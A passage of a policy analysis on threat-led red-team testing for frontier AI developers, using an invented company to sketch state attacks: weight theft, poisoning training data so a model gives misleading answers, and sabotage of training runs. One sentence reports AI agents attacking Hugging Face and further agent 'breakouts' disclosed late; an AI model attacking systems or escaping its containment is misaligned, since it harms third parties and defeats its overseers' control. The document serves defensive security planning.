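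The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how far a model can get through a network attack on its own. Attacking one of its simulated corporate networks takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. The model did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Developers have released stronger models since, so the best models can do at least this much.

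The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result is good evidence that a model can plan and carry out a long attack, but it is little evidence of whether a model could stay hidden from a competent security team for months, which matters more in a scenario about a top-tier state.

These developments also affect which scenarios count as threat-led. In 2024, a provider who wanted an AI agent to run most of an intrusion would have needed scenario X. After Anthropic's report, the provider could use the same attack in an ordinary scenario based on a recorded case, and save scenario X for something newer, such as the poisoned model. A developer that tests every three years should therefore review its old scenario X before each test, because a similar attack may since have been recorded, which would make the scenario threat-led.

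### Named attackers or assumed capabilities

A provider can start from specific actors, as the ECB prefers, or from what an attacker could do, as RAND's security levels do without naming any state. Defence planners have had the same argument for decades. In 2001, the US Department of Defense said it would plan less around who might attack and more around how they might fight. American nuclear regulators similarly define the size, training and weapons of a hypothetical attacking force, keep the exact details secret, and have mock attackers test power plants against it.

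The best argument for imitating a named attacker is that defenders detect behaviour, and a list of capabilities doesn't determine behaviour. An OC4 operation could use almost any of RAND's 38 vectors, so a red team told only to act at that level will probably choose the ones it is good at. A team imitating Volt Typhoon has to log in with valid accounts and avoid custom malware, even when malware would be quicker. The defenders then learn whether they would notice that group. New reports on Volt Typhoon can also show that the profile is wrong, whereas no report could show that an imaginary OC4 attacker would have acted differently.

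Basing a scenario on a named group prepares a developer for how that group has operated in the past, but doesn't help against an intelligence service with no public record. Attributing attacks to a particular state also adds a source of error, and the answer may not matter to the defenders, since a stolen signing key gives the same access whichever state holds it.

Testing against an assumed capability avoids these problems by stating the assumption openly. The control team might assume that the attacker can exploit an unknown flaw in the remote access system and has a cooperative employee, then test whether the remaining defences protect the weights. The team does not have to claim that a particular state has done this. Several developers could also use the same assumptions and compare their results, which is difficult if each provider picks a different attacker group.

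This approach leaves out the attacker's reasons for its choices, so it gives the red team no basis for deciding whether to take one model or wait for a better one, or whether to leave when nearly caught. The result also depends heavily on the access the control team grants. Testers given an administrator's account will probably reach the weights, while testers given a guest's account may not. Both tests could be labelled "OC5", the level at which RAND's experts disagreed most about what attackers can do.

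Under the ECB's TIBER-EU framework, a leg-up, or help the control team gives the testers, should not switch off a security control. The control team can therefore place testers behind a firewall but can't disable the monitoring software for them. A top-tier state might have a secret technique for disabling it. The red team would have to find such a technique itself, and if it failed, the test could overstate how well the monitoring would work against that state.

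The case for basing a scenario on a named attacker is strongest when the attacker's methods are well documented, as they are for Volt Typhoon or a criminal gang. For a top-tier state, the record can suggest motives, targets and patience but seldom tools, so a provider would do better to base the first three on the record and assume the tools. The provider's report would have to mark what was assumed, and the developer would have to state those assumptions alongside the test result. For example, the developer can use a finding that the defenders missed an intruder who already had an administrator's password, but a finding that they lost to a top-tier state would go beyond what the test could show.

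## A worked scenario for an AI developer, and what would fill its gaps

Lowmere, an invented company, trains frontier models in an EU country. No regulator requires it to run a threat-led test, but it has decided to follow TIBER-EU voluntarily. It rents computing power from a cloud provider and buys some training data from outside suppliers. Its defences meet RAND's SL3, which should stop most operations on the scale of a criminal syndicate's. Real developers may be in a similar position. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The FT relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not confirm the report.

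### The company and its attacker

The control team chooses three critical functions: keeping the weights secret, producing models that behave as designed, and finishing training runs on time. The red team's flags are to copy out a dummy file as large as the weights, to change a marked record in the training data, and to reach the controls that could stop a training run, without stopping one.

Lowmere then briefs the threat intelligence provider much as a bank would, and names the countries that support its supply chain. The ECB also wants the provider to ask which parts of the firm's network the likely attackers have targeted before, and whether anyone has compromised its suppliers. The provider may find something on suppliers, since they sometimes disclose breaches. But Lowmere worries most about country Y's foreign intelligence service, which has a strong motive and no public record of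 attacks. The provider ranks it first for intent and capability, although a score that counted recent incidents would put it last.

The provider grades every entry in the profile by the best evidence for it, and one recorded case is enough:

- AI developers: somebody has done this to an AI developer, whether or not a state was behind it.
- Other sectors: a state has done it to another kind of target.
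- Experts: there is no public case, but specialists think it likely or feasible.
- Unknown: there is no case and no usable expert judgement.

Because Y is invented, the grades show how well the public record on real states would support an entry of this kind.

| Element | Entry for Y's service | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Obtain abilities that Y's own models lack | Chinese companies' mass querying of American models | AI developers |
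| Plans for a crisis | Disrupt whatever it can reach | Volt Typhoon | Other sectors |
| Skills | Finds and uses unknown flaws | Operation Triangulation | Other sectors |
| Use of people | Recruits employees | An American jury's 2022 conviction of a former Twitter manager as a Saudi agent | Other sectors |
| Patience | Stays hidden for years | Volt Typhoon and Operation Triangulation | Other sectors |
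| Resources | Up to 1,000 people and $1 billion | RAND's OC5 level | Experts |
| Pace | How long it waits between steps | Scattered dates from other attackers, with no clear pattern | Unknown |
| Caution | How much exposure it would risk for a model | None | Unknown |
| Past operations | Which organisations it has attacked | None | Unknown |

### Three attacks on Lowmere

The provider writes one scenario for each kind of loss.

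*Theft of the weights (confidentiality).* Y's developers are a year behind, and its government wants Lowmere's newest model. The service finds out which engineers look after stored models, writes to two of them posing as a researcher they know, and takes control of one of their laptops. It collects passwords, works its way to the machines that hold the weights, and copies them out over several weeks. Y then runs the model without Lowmere's restrictions.

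*Tampering with training data (integrity).* Y expects foreign ministries to use Lowmere's next model. Y's service breaks into a company that sells Lowmere training data and alters a small share of the records before delivery, so that the finished model gives misleading answers on subjects that matter to Y. Lowmere sees an ordinary delivery from a supplier it knows.

*Sabotage of a training run (availability).* Y is in a confrontation with Lowmere's government and wants to delay a model with military uses. Its service has had hidden access to the data centre's management network for two years. The service now causes small faults that look like failing hardware, and Lowmere loses two months before anyone suspects an attack.

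Two cases help with the grading. In 2020, Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in software updates from the American company SolarWinds and used it to enter some customers' networks. In 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of an AI model. Nobody has suggested that a state was involved in the ByteDance case.

| Stage | Theft | Tampering | Sabotage |
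|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | AI developers (2024 emails to OpenAI's staff) | Other sectors (SolarWinds) | Other sectors (Volt Typhoon) |
| Initial access | AI developers (the same emails, with no known success) | Other sectors (SolarWinds) | Other sectors (Volt Typhoon) |
| Persistence | Other sectors (Volt Typhoon) | Other sectors (SolarWinds) | Other sectors (Volt Typhoon) |
| Credential access | Other sectors (Volt Typhoon) | Other sectors (SolarWinds) | Other sectors (Volt Typhoon) |
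| Lateral movement | Other sectors (Volt Typhoon) | Other sectors (SolarWinds) | Other sectors (Volt Typhoon) |
| Defence evasion | Other sectors (Operation Triangulation) | Experts: get altered records past Lowmere's checks | Other sectors (Stuxnet) |
| Discovery | Experts: find a poorly protected copy of the weights | Unknown: learn which data Lowmere will use | Unknown: learn when a run is vulnerable |
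| Final action | Experts: copy out a very large file | Experts: change how the model behaves | AI developers (ByteDance's intern) |

Discovery is marked "unknown" in the sabotage scenario even though Stuxnet is a close precedent. Stuxnet's builders knew the Iranian plant in great detail, but how they got that knowledge is not public, so a red team has no method to copy.

### What the grades add up to

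| | AI developers | Other sectors | Experts | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Theft | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Tampering | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Sabotage | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| All | 4 | 19 | 5 | 5 | 33 |

Recorded cases support 23 of the 33 entries (70%), more than the thin record on AI developers might suggest. They support all 15 entries from reconnaissance to lateral movement, but only three of the nine for defence evasion, discovery and the final action. The red team would therefore have evidence to follow until it was well inside Lowmere's network, but would have to rely mostly on assumptions as it approached the weights, the training data or the run. Those later stages are also where an attack on Lowmere would differ most from an attack on a bank.

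The evidence is also concentrated in a few of the 23 cases. Volt Typhoon alone supports nine entries and SolarWinds another five, so much of Y's supposed behaviour comes from one Chinese group and one Russian operation. A provider could substitute other cases, but it would still be borrowing Y's behaviour from them. Only Operation Triangulation and Stuxnet look clearly like top-priority operations, and they help support only four entries.

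The "AI developers" column has four entries only because the provider's rule doesn't require a well-supported link to a state. Nobody has shown that a state was behind the 2024 emails, the mass querying or the intern's interference. If the rule did require such a link, all four entries would move to "other sectors", where states have stolen technology, studied and deceived employees, and sabotaged equipment.

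The grades would also be lower if they covered procedures instead of tactics. Volt Typhoon's record is good evidence that a state can move through a network without malware, but a red team can't learn from it how Y would do so on machines built for training models.

These grades affect how Lowmere could use the scenarios under TIBER-EU. Sabotage could be tested as an ordinary threat-led scenario, since seven of its eight stages have a precedent. Tampering would need the single scenario X slot, because no state is known to have altered a model through its training data. Theft, the attack Lowmere fears most, could be classed either way. The provider could argue that states have stolen large amounts of data many times and that the weights are just another large file, but a strict test manager might reply that the two most important stages rest on expert opinion. Lowmere would also need scenarios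 with other attackers, because the proposals on a longlist have to differ in who carries them out.

### An insider in place of a break-in

Suppose Y's service recruits an engineer who maintains the stored models, so it no longer needs to phish anyone. The flag is the same, but the evidence changes at almost every stage of the theft.

| Stage | Remote intrusion | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | AI developers | Other sectors: a state recruited the Twitter manager |
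| Initial access | AI developers | AI developers: Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, used his ordinary access |
| Persistence | Other sectors | AI developers: Ding copied files for a year |
| Credential access | Other sectors | Not needed |
| Lateral movement | Other sectors | Not needed |
| Defence evasion | Other sectors | AI developers: Ding disguised the files as his own notes |
| Discovery | Experts | AI developers: Ding knew which files were valuable |
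| Exfiltration | Experts | Experts |

The insider version is the better documented of the two, because four of its six remaining stages have been recorded at an AI developer. But all four come from Ding's case, so a provider that based Y's insider only on him would be assuming that a recruited spy behaves like an engineer with private ambitions.

Two disclosures from late 2026 add a little. Before listing its shares in November, Anthropic told investors that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they joined. The quoted wording doesn't identify who sent the false applicants, and some people who apply for technology jobs under false names mainly want the salary.

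The other disclosure concerns OpenAI. In October, prosecutors accused one of its software engineers of hiding a recording device in an office where the company held highly confidential meetings, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*. Frudd's account does not link the engineer to any government. If the allegation is true, it shows that an insider can obtain valuable secrets without accessing the weights, so Lowmere might add a flag for its confidential meetings.

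In a remote intrusion, the red team might spend most of its 12 weeks getting in and moving around. With an insider, it starts next to the target and can spend that time finding and copying the weights, the two stages with the weakest evidence. The Bank of England advises the control team and the testers to agree on the insider's account, privileges and knowledge of the business, and to consider using real user profiles and live devices. Lowmere would probably have to tell one real engineer about the test. The engineer's access would be part of the scenario, so it should not count as a leg-up in the results.

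Different defences would also be tested. Checks on employees' behaviour and limits on who can read the weights would matter a great deal, and email filters would hardly matter. Developers have been investing in such defences. Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, that OpenAI has put up turnstiles and closed off parts of its offices, and that even senior vice-presidents at Meta need approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. A test with only a remote attacker would not cover most of these measures.

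The test would have to skip recruitment, because testers can't bribe or threaten a real employee. The control team has to assume that the recruitment has already succeeded. Lowmere would learn what a disloyal engineer could take but not whether its engineers would report an approach from Y. RAND's experts also thought recruitment was where top-priority operations differed most from routine ones.

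### Which gaps need secret intelligence

Ten of the 33 entries for the original profile and scenarios are based on expert judgement or have no basis. Four of the ten concern Y's service and six concern Lowmere.

| Gap | Who might fill it |
|---|---|
| Y's resources | National intelligence agencies |
| Y's pace | Agencies, and companies that have watched the service inside a victim's network |
| How much exposure Y would risk | Agencies with sources inside Y |
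| Y's past operations | Agencies, and other developers with unpublished incidents |
| Finding a copy of the weights | Lowmere's inventory of copies and its logs of who reads them |
| Copying out a very large file | Lowmere's and its cloud provider's records of outgoing traffic |
| Getting altered records past the checks | Lowmere's own trials with marked records |
| Changing the model's behaviour through its data | Experiments by Lowmere's researchers |
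| Learning which data Lowmere will use | The provider's search for what Lowmere and its suppliers have leaked |
| Learning when a run is vulnerable | The same search, and interviews with the staff who manage the runs |

Lowmere could therefore narrow six of the ten gaps without any classified information. Its own records would show what a skilled attacker could do, though not what Y would choose to do. They would also improve the test immediately. For example, if the logs showed that large transfers had left the storage machines in the past year without anyone questioning them, the provider could state that as a fact in the theft scenario.

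The security staff who keep the logs are not supposed to know about the test, so collecting this material without revealing the test is awkward. The Bank of England lets a provider use information from the firm's own threat intelligence staff as long as the test stays secret. Lowmere could ask for the logs as part of a routine audit, or have the control team collect them before it hires anyone. The ECB recommends giving the provider's report to the firm's intelligence staff after the test so that they can check their own work, which should improve the next set of records.

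Besides helping with the target, Lowmere's incident history could provide evidence for Y's reconnaissance stage. Blocked emails, rejected job applicants, strange approaches at conferences and visitors who tried the wrong door could each look trivial, but together they might show that somebody was studying the people who manage the weights. They still might not identify Y.

The four gaps about the attacker are harder to fill. The ECB allows providers to use human sources as well as public ones, so the provider could interview former intelligence officers. Their judgement might be excellent, but it would mostly change an entry from "unknown" to "experts", and their secrecy obligations would prevent them from describing the cases it was based on.

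### What governments gave CBEST

When the Bank of England (2014) announced CBEST, it said the scheme would use intelligence from government and from accredited companies. In the Bank's *Managing cyber risk*, Andrew Gracie, who launched CBEST, called it the only testing that "funnels intelligence direct from UK Government agencies". The Financial Times reported that the intelligence covered criminals, terrorists and "rogue states", according to ITPro's *Bank of England to simulate cyber attacks to test threat response*.

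Two years later, the procedure gave GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, a formal role. It appears in the Bank of England's *CBEST Intelligence-Led Testing* (2016):

- Before the test, where needed, GCHQ issued a register of the firm's internet assets.
- GCHQ reviewed the drafts of the Targeting Report and the Threat Intelligence Report, usually over three weeks, and sent early comments to the provider.
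- At the validation workshop, GCHQ presented an update on its own threat intelligence findings.
- Neither report was final until the provider had dealt with GCHQ's comments.

Not every test went through this review, and the Bank did not publish how many did. The Bank insisted that the red team receive both reports unredacted, so anything GCHQ added had to be fit for commercial testers to read. This probably kept the most sensitive details out.

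By 2024, the Bank's guide had replaced GCHQ's review with comments from the regulator. The only remaining link to GCHQ was a check that the firm had registered with the Early Warning Service of the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ. The service notifies organisations of threats to their networks, drawing partly on feeds available nowhere else. These alerts are useful to defenders, but they concern particular networks and don't describe how a state would plan an attack.

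The Bank gives no reason for the change. Speed might have been one, since the 2016 timetable depended partly on GCHQ's availability, but the average test has since grown from six or seven months to between nine and twelve. Commercial intelligence may have improved enough to make the review less necessary. Experts also worried that GCHQ could use the scheme for spying, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *GCHQ may be exploiting Bank of England cybersecurity regime for spying agenda* (2015). Context, an accredited company, declined to respond when asked whether the government might be conducting cyber espionage on British banks. That proves nothing, but the question is reasonable when a bank shares a list of its weaknesses with an intelligence agency.

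There is no public evidence of how much GCHQ's comments improved the scenarios. But the arrangement shows that an agency can take part in threat-led tests without handing over its files, by reading what a company has written and objecting to what it knows to be wrong.

### Who could supply intelligence in late 2026

Most frontier developers are American, so American arrangements would matter most to a real company in Lowmere's position. Several exist, but they mainly deal with other problems.

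Agencies have begun to publish what they know about attacks on AI companies. Their joint advisory in September 2026 described the tactics of Chinese firms that copied American models as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", Defense One reported. It listed Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The advisory is good evidence about motive, which was already one of the better-supported entries in Y's profile. But it concerns customers who copy models by querying them at scale, so it fills none of the four gaps about intruders.

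The agencies may also know less than their secrecy suggests. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Former officials have an interest in better-funded agencies, but they are also among the few people who can judge this.

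A second channel runs through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By May 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it examine unreleased models, and it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The information goes mostly from the developers to the government and concerns what models can do. The relationships could still be useful because staff on both sides already know each other and have agreed on how to handle secrets.

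In July, the White House also announced a group to bring AI developers together with companies that provide essential services. The group is meant to share the software vulnerabilities that advanced models discover, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). That description does not mention spies inside AI companies.

The body closest to what Lowmere's provider needs is an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, which does not seem to exist yet. American industries such as banking have these centres, where members exchange reports of attacks. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI centre and gave the work to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber director, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. In February 2026 a CISA official described it as an "ongoing policy dialogue"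 with no completion date that he knew of, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Hersman has since argued for an AI "threat fusion center" in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026).

Until something of that kind opens, developers can report to CISA, which published a playbook in January 2025 for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents. In its *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), CISA asks companies to report malicious activity, trends, incidents and vulnerabilities, and offers an encrypted web form. Some of the largest developers have also agreed to exchange threat information with each other, though outsiders can't see what they send.

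Cloud providers may know the most about how intruders behave. Microsoft, Google and Amazon employ threat intelligence teams, and each can see the same attacker moving through many customers' systems. They could tell Lowmere's provider how long a state group usually waits after stealing a password, a detail public reports rarely include. But Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, so they would be advising a competitor. Attackers can also get in through a cloud provider, as Storm-0558 did through Microsoft, and the provider's staff may be slow to propose a scenario that starts with their own employer. TIBER-EU partly addresses this by requiring at least one scenario to cover a shared technology supplier's systems when several firms include that supplier in a joint test.

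### Why so little reaches the provider

Developers have strong reasons to keep incidents to themselves. Rivals could use news of a break-in to win customers, and the news could move a listed company's share price. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, AI firms disclosed further breakouts by their agents, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Such firms will probably be even slower to disclose a break-in by a spy.

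Companies often cite the law, particularly antitrust law, as an obstacle to sharing threat intelligence. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) calls this a myth, because American agencies have said for over two decades that legitimate sharing about cyber security does not break antitrust law. It instead blames government clearing houses that fail to deliver anything timely or useful, and opposes the new one that the White House proposed in 2026. This criticism applies to exchanges of technical indicators, which quickly go out of date. It applies less to what Lowmere needs, because an account of how a state group behaves can still be useful a year later.

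The legal protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was also in doubt at the end of 2026. The act shields companies that monitor their networks defensively and share what they find, and CNA reported in November that it would expire the following month. If Congress let it lapse, developers' lawyers would have a new reason to be cautious about sharing, even if antitrust rules allowed it.

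The White House has assigned AI security to a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which in November discussed national standards for developers to report incidents and share security information. The task force did not include CISA, which has the most practice exchanging threat information with companies. Experts said in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) that the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA. An AI developer might likewise struggle to find someone in government who was used to answering its questions.

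Secrecy is the hardest obstacle, because the information that would help Lowmere most is also the most dangerous to release. If an agency told the provider that Y's service waits three weeks before using a stolen password, Y might work out that it had been watched, and during which operation. Security clearances reduce the number of people who can leak the fact, but it is hard to keep it among cleared people once it shapes what the red team does on a live network.

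Developers have partly got round this by bringing in people who already know classified information. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. These people can't repeat classified facts, and they are too close to the company to write its scenarios. They could still read a draft and tell the control team that a scenario looked naive, though the provider would have to accept their judgment without seeing the evidence.

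An agency could do the same with current information, on the model of GCHQ's reviews. It would mark each entry in Y's profile as consistent with what it knew, inconsistent, or without comment. Even a mark can reveal something to the red team and the control team, who would see it during the test, and to the developer's intelligence staff, who would see the report afterward. The agency could lower the risk by commenting only on the choice of scenario, such as by advising Lowmere to test the insider rather than the remote intrusion. The red team would then be using the right kind of attack, but it would still have to guess how long Y's service waits between steps.
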